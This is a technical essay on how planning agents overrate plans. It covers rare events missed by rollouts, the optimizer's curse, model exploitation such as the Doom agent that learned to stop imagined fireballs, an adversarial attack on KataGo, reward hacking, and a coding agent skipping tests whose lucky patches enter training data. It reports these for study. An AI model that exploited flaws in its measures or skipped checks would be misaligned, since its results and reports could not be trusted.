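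Gilbert and Wilson's account could also explain why people expect events to affect their feelings more than they do. In *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases* (2023), participants predicted how they would feel in several virtual-reality scenes, then reported weaker feelings when they experienced them. The result fits the account but does not show that missing details caused the difference.

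### How often accurate rollouts miss a rare event

Even a perfect simulator misses rare events if the planner runs it only a few times. If an event has probability p in each independent rollout, the chance that n rollouts all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an event with a 1 percent chance, 20 rollouts miss it about 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82).

| Chance of the event in each rollout | Chance that 20 rollouts miss it | Chance that 100 rollouts miss it | Rollouts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
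|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | under 0.01% | 29 |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 2,995 |

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to install a software update. The agent gains 1 point if the update works but loses 1,000 points in the 1 percent of cases where it destroys data, so the update's average value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01. An agent whose 20 rollouts all go well will value the update at +1 and install it. If one rollout shows the data loss, the agent will value it at about −49. Across many agents, the estimates average out to the correct value, so the method is statistically unbiased. Yet 82 percent of the agents are too optimistic, because none of their rollouts shows the data loss. The students in Hertwig and colleagues' experiment neglected rare results partly for the same reason.

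A planner can avoid treating an unseen event as impossible. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people do this by combining what they imagine with a prior assumption about how likely events tend to be. If an event occurs in k of n samples, the estimated probability is

(k + β) / (n + 2β)

where β sets the strength of the assumption. With β = 1, an event that never appears in 20 rollouts gets a probability of 1/22, or 4.5 percent. Zhu and colleagues also estimated β from how often English texts use phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely". That gave 0.27, which would lower the estimate to 1.3 percent. Either figure would be far too high for a one-in-a-million event.

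The planner can also deliberately include the event in some rollouts, a technique called *importance sampling*. If the agent simulates data loss in half of its rollouts, it must count each of those as 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 of a rollout, and each of the others as 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. The chance that 20 rollouts all leave out the data loss is then about one in a million. But both methods require the planner to have thought of the event, and importance sampling also requires a reasonable estimate of its probability.

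The table assumes that the rollouts are independent and that each includes the event with its true probability. Twenty rollouts from one language model may all start from the same mistaken assumption and so all miss the event. The simulator may also produce the event too rarely or never, and then more rollouts help little or not at all.

### Events missing from the training data

A learned world model's training data may contain no examples of a rare event. If something happens once in 10,000 trials on average, a dataset of 10,000 trials has a 37 percent chance of containing no example. A model trained on that dataset may give the event a probability close to zero, and running a million rollouts instead of twenty would then do little to reveal it. The student who never saw the 32 was in a similar position, but she might have seen it if she had kept clicking.

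Datasets can also leave out common events, such as a robot's failed grasps, although a model may still predict some of them from similar cases.

Some models cannot simulate a rare outcome, however much data they are trained on. MuZero predicts a single future for each action, so its rollouts cannot show the same move sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing. Its value estimate can still reflect the failures, because training adjusts that estimate towards the average result.

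### Search that follows learned expectations

Planning programs often use a neural network to decide which branches to examine first. MuZero and many Go programs use a version of the following rule, which picks the move with the highest score at each point in the search:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's estimated value so far, and P is its *prior*, the probability the network assigned to the move before any search. N is how many times the search has examined the position, n is how many times it has tried this move, and c is a constant that controls how widely the program explores.

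Suppose a position has two moves that look equally good, and the network gives one a prior of 0.9999 and the other 0.0001. The search will not try the unlikely move until it has visited the position about 10,000 times. MuZero runs only 800 simulations per search in board games, and only some of those reach a given position several moves ahead. During training, developers usually add random noise to the priors for the program's next move so that the search sometimes tries unlikely moves, but they do not usually add it deeper in the search, which includes the opponent's replies.

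In March 2016, the Go program AlphaGo lost the fourth game of its match against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol after Lee played an unexpected move, the 78th of the game. DeepMind, AlphaGo's developer, said afterwards that the program had estimated the chance of a person playing that move at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo also misjudged the position after the move, still estimating its chance of winning at about 70 percent. That estimate fell sharply only around move 87.

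A later attack exposed a more lasting weakness. In 2022, a team including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The program eventually won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, though it did not play Go well in general. It lured KataGo into forming a loop of stones, then surrounded and captured the loop, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late to save. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

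KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself, and strong players rarely create loops of stones, so it probably had little practice evaluating them. Longer searches helped only partly, because the search could reach the dangerous positions but the network evaluated them incorrectly.

KataGo's developers then added positions with loops to its training. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on such positions, repeated training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the loop. Adding examples of a missing event can therefore teach a program to handle those examples without removing the underlying weakness.

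*Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, by Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), explains why a planner might reasonably search in this selective way. In their algorithm, the planner looks further along a branch only if the expected benefit of changing its choice outweighs the extra time. In a simulated maze, an inexperienced planner searched in all directions almost equally, while one with some experience searched mainly towards the goal. Sezener and colleagues argue that the algorithm also reproduces patterns in how people and animals plan.

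The method depends on the planner knowing how uncertain its estimates are. Suppose the best action has an estimated value of 10 and another has an estimated value of 8. If looking further would typically shift the lower estimate by about 2 points, the expected benefit of looking is about 0.17 points. If the typical shift is only half a point, the expected benefit is less than 0.00001. A planner that is confident but wrong about a branch will therefore calculate almost no benefit from looking further, and so is unlikely to discover its mistake.

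### Language models that write the typical continuation

A language model can give a rare event the right probability and still almost never write about it. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a separate procedure picks one. Many developers adjust that procedure with a setting called *temperature*, T, which changes each probability p to

q = p^(1/T) / (the sum of p^(1/T) over all the options)

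A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the more likely options, and at zero the procedure always picks the most likely one.

Suppose a model simulates a backup command and correctly gives "complete" a probability of 99 percent and "failed" 1 percent. At a temperature of 0.5, it will write "failed" in only about 1 rollout in 9,800. A 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure would take about 29,000 rollouts, instead of 299 at a temperature of 1. Another common setting, *top-p sampling*, keeps only the likeliest options that together reach a chosen total probability, such as 95 percent, which would remove "failed" completely here.

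Low temperatures can also hide outcomes that are common overall but come in many forms. Suppose a command succeeds 30 percent of the time and otherwise produces one of 14 error messages, each with a 5 percent chance. At a temperature of 0.5, the model would predict success 72 percent of the time, and at zero it would always do so. But if every message began with the word "Error", the model would first sample either success or "Error", and low temperatures would favour failure. The same simulator could thus overestimate or underestimate the chance of success depending on how a program words its messages.

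Training can also make a model's answers more typical. Jiayi Zhang and colleagues argued in 2025 that people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer familiar text, so training on their ratings makes the answers less varied. They found that models gave more varied answers when asked to list several possibilities with their probabilities. An agent could prompt itself the same way to find unlikely outcomes, but it would also have to consider them when making its decision. The students who wrote worst-case scenarios for their assignments still ignored them when they predicted when they would finish.

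How often events appear in text also differs from how often they happen. People write far more about plane crashes than about uneventful flights, so a language model might exaggerate dramatic dangers and overlook dull ones, such as a backup that silently skips a folder. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often each event occurs in the model's rollouts with how often it really happens, for example by planting hazards in a test environment.

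### Several errors under one name

Neglect of rare branches has several causes, only some of which are common to people and machines. The remedy depends on the cause, and extra rollouts help only when the simulator can produce the missing event.

| Cause | People | Machines | Do more rollouts help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few samples | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The event is missing from past experience or training data | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
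| Learned values steer the search away from a branch | Probably | Yes | Sometimes, but it may take very many |
| A large loss stops the search | Yes | Not in standard planning programs | Not if the search stops every time |
| The simulation leaves out something relevant | Yes | Yes, though not always for the same reason | Not if every rollout leaves it out |
| Sampling settings favour typical outcomes | No direct equivalent | Yes, in many language models | A little, but changing the settings helps more |

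The clearest errors that people and machines share are sampling too little and lacking experience of the event. Both follow from the statistics of sampling, so they affect a student clicking buttons and a program running rollouts in much the same way. Learned values may also steer search in both people and machines, but the evidence about people is less direct.

Abandoning a possible future at a large loss seems to be a human habit. A standard tree search adds the loss to the total and keeps searching past it. However, a neural network guiding the search could learn to avoid such branches if large losses rarely led to larger gains in its training games.

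Partial simulation is harder to compare between people and language models. People could see the cannonball but left it out when the question did not mention it. A language model that predicts what appears on a screen may also fail to account for a deleted file, but the screen may never have shown that the file was gone. To test for the human error, a researcher could give a model all the relevant facts, then check whether its predictions change when the question mentions one of them.

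## How choosing the best-looking plan exploits errors in the model

A planner can consider every relevant future and make predictions that are right on average, yet still expect too much from the plan it picks, because it tends to pick one that random error has made look too good. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) used the term *optimizer's curse* for the disappointment that follows, on average, from choosing the option with the highest noisy estimate.

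### How much selection alone inflates an estimate

Suppose several plans are equally good, and the planner's estimate of each is off by an independent random amount with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Its estimate of any single plan is right on average. But in Smith and Winkler's example with three such plans, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The overestimate grows with the number of plans.

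| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the best-looking plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 standard deviations |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

If a student's time estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of two days, the quickest-looking of ten equally good timetables will on average take about three days longer than she expects. The same arithmetic applies to a program, but a program may compare thousands of plans rather than the handful a person usually compares.

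Real plans differ in value, which makes the curse weaker. As the true values move further apart, the best plan more often has the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced some miscalculated figures for this case but did not change the pattern. Suppose the true values of 100 plans and the errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 3.55 above the value of the average plan, and half of that difference is real. The planner is therefore right to choose that plan, which is worth about 1.77 more than an average one, but its estimate is about 1.77 too high.

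Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with what the planner knew beforehand. In the simplest case, the corrected value is

m + (estimate − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where m is the average value of similar plans, τ² is the variance of their true values, and σ² is the variance of the error. This is a form of the outside view, because it moves each estimate towards the record of similar cases.

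The correction can change the choice if some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose that similar plans are worth 5 on average, with a variance of 4. A familiar plan has an estimate of 10 and an error variance of 1, so its corrected value is 9. An unfamiliar plan has an estimate of 12 and an error variance of 16, so its corrected value is 6.4. But the correction requires knowing how noisy each estimate is, and a learned model's estimates of its own errors are often inaccurate.

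### Why search finds the model's mistakes

Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, a study of planning for self-driving cars, prove a simple relation between the planner's errors and the cost of a wrong choice. Let V(a) be the true value of plan a, and e(a) the error in its estimate. The planner chooses plan c, but the best plan is b. Since c had the highest estimate,

V(c) + e(c) ≥ V(b) + e(b)

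and therefore

V(b) − V(c) ≤ e(c) − e(b)

The left side is what the planner loses by not choosing the best plan. This loss can't exceed the difference between the errors for the chosen plan and the best plan, so accurate estimates for all the other plans don't protect the planner.

Suppose a model is nearly perfect on 999 plans but overrates one useless plan so much that it looks best. A developer who checks 20 of the 1,000 plans at random has a 2 percent chance of including the bad one, while a planner that scores them all will choose it every time. A model's average accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on the plans a search selects.

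Learned models also tend to make their largest errors where they have little data, and a planner has to search there to improve on recorded behaviour. Recordings of competent drivers, for example, seldom show what happens when a car brakes later or pulls out earlier than usual. If the model wrongly predicts that late braking is safe and saves time, the planner will favour it. A search can also find plans that the model wrongly predicts will succeed.

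A model can also mistake correlation for causation in ordinary data. Qu and colleagues point out that drivers brake hard when they are in danger, so a model trained to predict collisions may learn that braking makes a collision more likely. A planner that used this prediction would avoid braking just when it needed to brake. Qu and colleagues therefore penalise their collision predictor during training whenever extra braking raises the predicted risk.

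### How errors compound over steps

In a rollout of several steps, the model predicts each new situation from the last one it predicted, so an early mistake affects every later prediction. The rollout may also reach a situation that could never occur in reality. The model has no data on such situations, so its next prediction is even less reliable.

For example, suppose a robot earns 1 point for each step it stays on a narrow ledge. The model predicts that it will never fall, but it really has a 1 percent chance of falling after each step, and it earns nothing once it has fallen. With an effective horizon of h steps, the predicted return is h and the real return is

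h / (1 + 0.01 × (h − 1))

At a horizon of 10, the model predicts 10 points and the robot earns 9.2 on average. At a horizon of 100, the model predicts 100 and the robot earns 50.3. Making the horizon 10 times as long makes the optimism gap about 60 times as large, because the robot has more chances to fall and more rewards to lose when it does.

### The imagined game with no fireballs

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber gave a well-known early demonstration of model exploitation in 2018. They used a scene from the video game Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded a player that moved at random, trained a neural network to predict what would happen next, trained a new agent entirely inside the network's predictions, and then tested the agent in the real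 game.

A temperature setting controlled how random the imagined game was, much as it does for a language model's text. The table gives the average scores of agents trained at five temperatures. An agent that moved at random in the real game scored 210.

| Temperature | Score in the imagined game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
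| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the imagined game hardly ever fired. The agent survived almost to the end without learning to dodge, and did no better than random movement in the real game. This was partly due to the problem described in the previous section, since the simulation left out a common event. But in early experiments the agent had also found errors in the simulation by itself, learning to move in ways that stopped the imagined monsters from firing or made a fireball disappear as it formed.

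More randomness made such tricks less reliable. At a temperature of 1.15, the imagined game was harder than the real one, and the agent scored higher in the real game than in training. At 1.30, the real score fell, perhaps because the imagined game had become too unpredictable for the agent to learn much from it. The agent with the highest imagined score had the lowest real score, so Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best temperature only by testing agents in the real game.

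### When a model reverses the ranking of two policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives model exploitation a formal definition. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, that it ranks in the wrong order:

J_model(π) > J_model(π′), but J_real(π) < J_real(π′)

J_model is the expected return according to the model, and J_real is the expected return in reality. The traveller's mistake fits this definition because she ranked the bus above the taxi, although the taxi was worth more.

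A reversed ranking is different from optimism. If the traveller had overvalued every option by £12, her optimism gap would have been large, but she would still have made the right choice. A model that undervalues the best policy can reverse a ranking without overvaluing any policy. The definition also covers pairs of policies that a planner never compares, so a model can be exploitable even if no planner has exploited it.

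The main theorem states that such reversals are almost unavoidable when the planner can choose from a large enough set of policies. The set must include every small variation of at least one policy, such as braking with a probability of 50 percent, 50.1 percent and so on. The only exceptions are when the model and reality rank all the policies in the set identically, or when one of the two gives every policy the same return.

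The proof treats each policy as a point on a map, with its expected return as the height of the ground. The model and reality give different landscapes over this map. If their steepest uphill directions differ at some point, then some direction from that point leads uphill in one landscape and downhill in the other. A small step forwards and a small step backwards along that line give two policies whose ranking in the model is the reverse of their ranking in reality. Such reversals are ruled out only if the steepest uphill directions agree everywhere, in which case the paper proves that the two rankings are identical.

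The theorem still holds even if we consider only good policies, meaning all those whose return is within any fixed margin of the best, however small. An imperfect model may correctly rank a short list of fixed policies, but the paper gives no general rule for when it will.

The same proof covers *reward hacking*, in which an agent does well on a faulty measure of success. The agent may predict a plan's outcome perfectly, but the measure gives that outcome the wrong score.

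### How far ahead a planner can safely look

The theorem does not establish how large a reversal will be, and many reversals are too small to matter. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore also considers the case where only reversals larger than a chosen tolerance ε count. In such a reversal, the model rates one policy better by more than ε, but the other is actually better by more than ε. The traveller's model rated the bus £7 better, but the taxi was actually £5 better, so her reversal counts at any tolerance below £5.

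The paper then calculates a *safe horizon*, the longest effective horizon at which no reversal of this size can occur. It assumes that each step earns between 0 and 1 point. The model's error, δ, is the largest amount by which it misjudges the probability of any result of any action in any situation. For the robot on the ledge, δ is 0.01. The safe horizon is

H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

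The robot on the ledge is the worst case because, for a given model error and horizon, no policy's predicted return can be further from its real return. Suppose the model ranks one policy above another by more than ε, but in reality the second is better by more than ε. The errors in the two predicted returns must then add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them exceeds ε. The safe horizon is the horizon at which the worst-case error equals ε.

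If the tolerance is 1 point, the most that a single step can earn, the formula becomes

H = 1 + 1/√δ

| Model error δ | Safe horizon | Discount factor for that horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 4 steps | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | about 33 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 0.99 |

Planning ten times as far ahead requires a model error about a hundred times smaller. At Dreamer's effective horizon of 333 steps, the formula would require an error below about 1 in 110,000. The requirement is looser if the tolerance grows with the horizon. For a reversal worth a tenth of the highest possible return, the safe horizon with a model error of δ is 1 + 1/(9δ), which is about 12 steps when δ is 0.01 and 112 when δ is 0.001.

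The effective horizon depends on the discount factor, so shorter rollouts alone do not meet the condition. Dreamer's developers would have to lower the discount factor to shorten its effective horizon, which would make the agent give less weight to distant consequences.

The result applies only to problems with a finite number of situations and actions, and δ is hard to measure because it depends on the model's largest error across all situations and actions. If the model is completely wrong about one action in one situation, δ is 1 and the safe horizon falls to 2 steps, even if the planner never reaches that situation. Because the guarantee also covers the worst possible environment, a planner in an easier one may be able to look much further ahead without a large reversal.

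### Experiments that found little exploitation

In practice, exploitation is sometimes small. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) built a planner that starts from actions proposed by a trained policy and adjusts them to raise the predicted return, which might encourage exploitation. They tested it on Acrobot Swingup, in which a simulated double pendulum has to swing upright, and found only small differences between predicted and actual returns over ten test episodes for each of three training runs. They think the short horizon and the replanning at every step probably explain this.

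The planner also searched very little, adjusting five candidates once each and using the world model 75 times per decision. PlaNet, an older planner in the same tests, used its model 120,000 times per decision. Selecting from so few candidates tends to inflate the estimate less. Spieler and Behnke checked only this task and note that models of other environments may be less accurate.

Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, found a large optimism gap that hardly depended on how the planner searched. A simulated robot had to reach a series of goals without touching hazards, using a world model trained only on recorded data. Some planners sampled thousands of random action sequences and refined the best, while others gradually improved a single plan using the slope of the model's predictions. With 10-step plans, all of them predicted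 between 2.05 and 2.19 points more than they later earned, and with 30-step plans, between 2.41 and 2.56 points more. Reaching a goal earned a bonus of 1 point.

Younger attributes the gap to the value estimate at the end of each plan, which was deliberately fitted to the better actions in the training data. If that is right, much of the optimism existed before any planner chose a plan. However, all the planners used the same model and tried to maximise the same predicted score, so they may have exploited the same errors to the same extent. Comparing chosen plans with unchosen ones would show how much optimism selection added. The slightly larger gap for longer plans is also hard to interpret, because each plan length had its own world model.

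The model predicted hazards more reliably than reward. When a plan kept a safe distance from hazards in the model, the robot touched a hazard within the next 10 steps about once in 2,000 times, compared with about once in 30 when the plan did not. Between a fifth and a quarter of the episodes in the main comparison still ended in contact with a hazard, but the model had usually flagged the plan as unsafe shortly before. The main problem was therefore that the planners had no safe alternative, rather than that they had found plans that only looked safe.

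### Short horizons and frequent replanning

The simplest remedy is to simulate only a few steps, which gives errors less time to compound. But a planner that simulates too few steps misses delayed consequences. In Spieler and Behnke's tests, an earlier method that looked one step ahead did worse on three of four tasks than Dreamer's policy did without planning. Longer horizons also lowered performance in some environments, perhaps because the model became less accurate. In Younger's experiment, however, all the planners were safer with longer plans, although the change of model may explain some of this.

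Shortening the rollout also makes planning depend more on the value estimate. If that estimate is too optimistic, as it was in Younger's experiment, looking fewer steps ahead will not remove the error.

Most of these planners carry out only the first action of a plan, observe the result and plan again. This stops a rollout's errors from building up in the real world. If a car drifts further than the model predicted, the next plan starts from its true position. But replanning can't undo an irreversible first action, and each round of planning may select an overrated plan. All of Younger's planners replanned at every step and still touched hazards.

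Replanning also takes time. On a fast graphics processor, Spieler and Behnke's planner needed about 0.018 seconds per decision for the pendulum. Younger's preferred method needed 0.4 to 0.7 seconds for 10-step plans and 2.2 to 3.6 seconds for longer ones, which would be too slow for a car in traffic.

### Penalties for disagreement between models

Another remedy is to train several models on the same data, each from a different random starting point. They tend to agree where data are plentiful and to disagree where data are scarce. The planner can then score each plan by

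average predicted return − λ × disagreement

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The plan that one model greatly overrates will lose some of its advantage if the others do not share the error.

Spieler and Behnke added a penalty of this kind, based on disagreement between several value estimates, to two planners, TD-MPC2 and BMPC. On eight tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, TD-MPC2's average score fell from 761 to 166, and BMPC's fell from 769 to 608. One task, in which the robot reaches for a target, had much higher scores than the others and dominated both averages. Excluding that task, TD-MPC2's average fell by 12 percent and BMPC's rose by 28 percent. On 16 other tasks, the penalty slightly lowered TD-MPC2's average and slightly raised BMPC's.

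These results come from only three training runs per task, but they show that the same penalty can help one planner and harm another. The penalty makes the planner avoid unfamiliar plans, including good ones. It also misses errors that all the models share. If their training data includes no failed grasps, the models may all predict success, leaving the plan unpenalized.

### Asking which imagined future looks real

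A penalty leaves the model's errors in place. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, try to correct them with comparisons that a person could make without any expertise. The person sees two imagined sequences and says which is more realistic. Training then adjusts the model to make the preferred sequence more probable. If L₁ and L₂ are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the two sequences, the training method treats the chance that a person prefers the first as

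1 / (1 + e^(L₂ − L₁))

The question must be about realism, not success. Someone asked which route through a maze is better might choose one that passes through a wall because it reaches the goal sooner, and that answer would reinforce the model's error.

RENEW's questions are mostly about situations where several copies of the model disagree. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested RENEW on models of mazes, with 1,600 comparisons for each. The table shows how often the models predicted the next step correctly, averaged over ten runs.

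| Maze size | Before repair | Comparisons from random situations | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

The advantage over random situations was smaller in the larger mazes. Even at 95 percent accuracy per step, most 15-step rollouts would contain a mistake if errors were independent. The maze test also measured only prediction accuracy, not whether a planner made better choices afterwards.

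Comparisons carry much less information than direct experience. Models trained from scratch without RENEW's targeting needed about a million comparisons to match a model trained on 1,000 observed steps. Those comparisons also came from a program that knew the true outcome. People would make mistakes, and would more easily spot a robot passing through a wall than a slightly wrong estimate of friction.

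### Trusting unrealistic rollouts less

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, leave the world model as it is but reduce the reward for rollouts that look unreliable. They train a robot policy inside a video world model, and a second network gives each short clip a score H between 0 and 1, with higher scores for less realistic clips. The reward becomes

(1 − αH) × R

where R is the original reward and α, usually 0.3, sets the strength of the penalty.

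The researchers trained the second network by comparing generated clips with recordings of what really happened. It could then judge new clips without a recording. On 50 clips labelled by people, it separated realistic from unrealistic ones with an AUROC of 0.94. A standard measure of image quality scored 0.31, worse than chance, so a clear image was not evidence of an accurate prediction.

On three sets of simulated household tasks from LIBERO, the method raised the average success rate from 48.7 percent before training in the world model to 63.7 percent. Most of this gain came from the training itself, which reached 60.9 percent without the realism score. Adding the score raised success by 8 points on one set and 2.6 on another, but lowered it by 2.4 points on the third. A stronger penalty, with α = 1, turned that loss into a gain of 2.2 points. But Chen and colleagues found this setting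 by comparing test results, and choosing the best of several settings is also subject to the optimizer's curse.

On a real humanoid robot, the full method succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 29 for an earlier method of training in a world model and 27 for the original policy. Differences this small could be due to chance.

With α at 0.3, a completely unrealistic success still keeps 70 percent of its reward after the penalty, while a realistic failure gets none. The policy can therefore still learn from false successes, though training will favor realistic ones. The penalty also doesn't correct the error when an action that would really work fails in the simulation, because the reward is already zero.

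### Giving the model the failures it lacks

Qu and colleagues' system, SAFER, trains the world model on some of the situations that ordinary driving records leave out. In a simulator, partly trained driving programs make mistakes and keep driving until the consequences follow. The researchers also interfere with a competent program, for instance by keeping the throttle open when it would brake, but only while it still has time to stop. An expert program records what it would do in each resulting situation and how good that situation is.

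The car's planner compares 135 candidate manoeuvres every tenth of a second and looks 1.6 seconds ahead. It subtracts a penalty for the predicted risk of collision and acts on a weighted average of the 16 best candidates, which makes it less dependent on a single lucky estimate. As the planner drives in the simulator, the system keeps training the model on the situations the planner's choices lead to. This continued training matters because each correction changes which plan looks best, and the new favourite may depend on an uncorrected error. KataGo's developers met a similar problem when new attackers found new weaknesses after each defence.

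On test routes in the driving simulator CARLA, SAFER completed an average of 95% of each route, the highest of the methods compared. It also earned the highest reward in a second simulator, in both ordinary and dangerous traffic. These scores measure driving as a whole, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from reducing exploitation of model errors. In CARLA, the system received an exact overhead map of nearby vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, which a real car would have to infer from its sensors.

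The method needs a place where crashes do no harm and an expert that can judge any situation. Training continues for up to a million further steps in the simulator. This updates the predictions of movement, reward and collision risk, but not the estimate of a situation's long-run value, because only the expert can supply that. If that estimate is too high for some unusual situation, the planner can keep steering towards it.

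## Mistaking luck, imagined results or one's own choices for evidence

A planner with an accurate world model can still overrate a plan by drawing the wrong conclusion from what it has recorded or simulated. It may copy a gamble that succeeded by luck, assume it will have information that it won't have when it chooses, or treat its own action as evidence about the world.

### Copying what came before a high return

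Some agents learn to act by imitating recorded attempts at a task. In *return conditioning*, developers label each attempt with its return, meaning its total reward, and train a model to predict the action from the situation and the return. When the agent is used, the model is given a high return as input and the agent takes the action it predicts. Decision Transformer (2021) is the best-known example.

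Suppose an agent can take a sure 6 points or gamble on an even chance of 10 or 0. The gamble is worth 5 on average, so the agent should take the 6. But every recorded attempt that earned 10 was a gamble, so an agent asked for 10 will always gamble and earn only 5 on average.

Bayes' rule shows why. The model learns

p(a | s, R) ∝ p(a | s) × p(R | s, a)

The first factor on the right is how often the recorded attempts took action a in situation s, and the second is the chance that this action produces the return R. The equation doesn't include the action's average return. More data or a larger network makes these probabilities more accurate but doesn't change the choice. Gambling would be correct if only a score of 10 were useful, so the mistake is using this method to get a high average.

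Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example with a sure 1 point and two losing gambles. One gamble also pays 1 point half the time, but it averages −2.5. If the recordings contain each action equally often, this gamble accounts for a third of the attempts that returned 1. An agent asked for 1 point will therefore choose it a third of the time and average

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

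They prove that such an agent can reliably reach a target only if the past attempts that reached it had the same mix of chance outcomes as attempts in general. The attempts that returned 10 fail this condition, because the gamble won in all of them. Tasks without chance always meet it, since a sequence of actions that worked once will work again. Most of the standard test tasks involved little or no chance, which hid the problem.

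Their remedy, ESPER, sorts the recorded attempts into groups and labels each attempt with its group's average return. One network assigns the groups, and another uses them to predict what happens next. Training pushes the first network towards groups that don't help predict chance events but are still informative about the agent's actions. Ideally, all the gambles in the example above would share the label 5 and all the sure choices the label 6, so asking for the highest label would select the sure choice.

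The table compares ESPER, return conditioning and CQL, which estimates the average value of each action. The best possible average score is 1.

| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The number puzzle 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Return conditioning handles chance poorly, but it is not the worst method on every task, since it beat CQL at Connect Four. Later in 2022, Mengjiao Yang and colleagues proposed a similar remedy, in which the agent conditions only on the part of an outcome that its actions control.

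Developers make the same selection when they train a language-model agent only on its successful attempts. If the agent skips a test and its patch happens to work, that attempt enters the training data. A world model trained on the same attempts could learn that skipping the test is safe, much as robot models trained on successful grasps learned to predict that cups rise.

People also give too much weight to luck when they judge decisions. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described medical decisions and gambles to students, who rated the same decision higher when it had turned out well. The students knew the odds, just as Decision Transformer's training data can include the failed gambles. But they were judging other people's decisions, so the experiment does not show that they would have copied a lucky gamble.

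### Planning as if the hidden facts were known

A program that plays cards cannot see its opponent's hand. One common way to handle this, *determinization*, is to deal the hidden cards at random, solve the game as if every card were visible, and average each move's results over many deals. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), a review of search methods, describes the technique's use in the card game Magic: The Gathering.

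The simulated player can choose different later moves for different deals, even though the real player can't tell the deals apart. *Combining Prediction of Human Decisions with ISMCTS in Imperfect Information Games* (2017) explains that this error, called *strategy fusion*, distorts the estimated value of earlier moves.

Suppose an agent can take a sure 6 points or enter a room with two doors, one of which hides a prize worth 10. It may open only one door and has no information about which is right. The prize is behind the left door in half of its simulations and the right door in the other half, and the simulated agent always opens the correct one. The agent therefore values entering the room at 10 and chooses it over the sure 6, although entering is worth only 5 on average. Once inside, it correctly values each door at 5, but it can no longer take the 6.

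In general,

E[ maxₐ Q(a, w) ] ≥ maxₐ E[ Q(a, w) ]

where w is the hidden fact and Q(a, w) is the value of action a when w is true. The left side is the average of the maxima, 10 in this example, and the right side is the maximum of the averages, 5. The inequality holds because, whatever w is, the best action for that case is at least as good as the action that is best on average. The two sides are equal only if a single action is best in every possible case.

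The difference between the two sides is the *expected value of perfect information*, the most that learning w before choosing could be worth. A planner that assumes foresight has already counted this benefit, so it won't give up any reward to get information. Suppose a hint reveals the right door but reduces the reward by 1 point. Taking the hint is worth 9, more than the sure 6. But the planner values entering without the hint at 10, so it doesn't take the hint. Similarly, a software agent might imagine the correct repair for each possible fault and skip the test that would identify the actual fault.

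More simulations only bring the estimate closer to 10. Unlike the optimizer's curse, this error can occur even if every simulated result is exactly right.

Sometimes the planner will learn the hidden fact in time to act on it. The traveller can count on switching to a taxi if the bus stop display will show any delay, but not if she will find out only once the bus is stuck in traffic.

One remedy is to make the simulated player choose a single action for all the situations it cannot tell apart. Another is to reveal the hidden facts later in the simulation. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) tested this on several games and found the largest improvements where strategy fusion mattered most. In the two-door example, hiding the prize's location until the simulated agent has opened a door gives the correct value of 5.

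Some participants in Deng and colleagues' experiment seemed to make the opposite error, treating their own later choice as a coin toss. Someone who planned this way would value a future choice between a known 10 and a known 0 at 5, although it is worth 10.

### Reading one's own action as a clue

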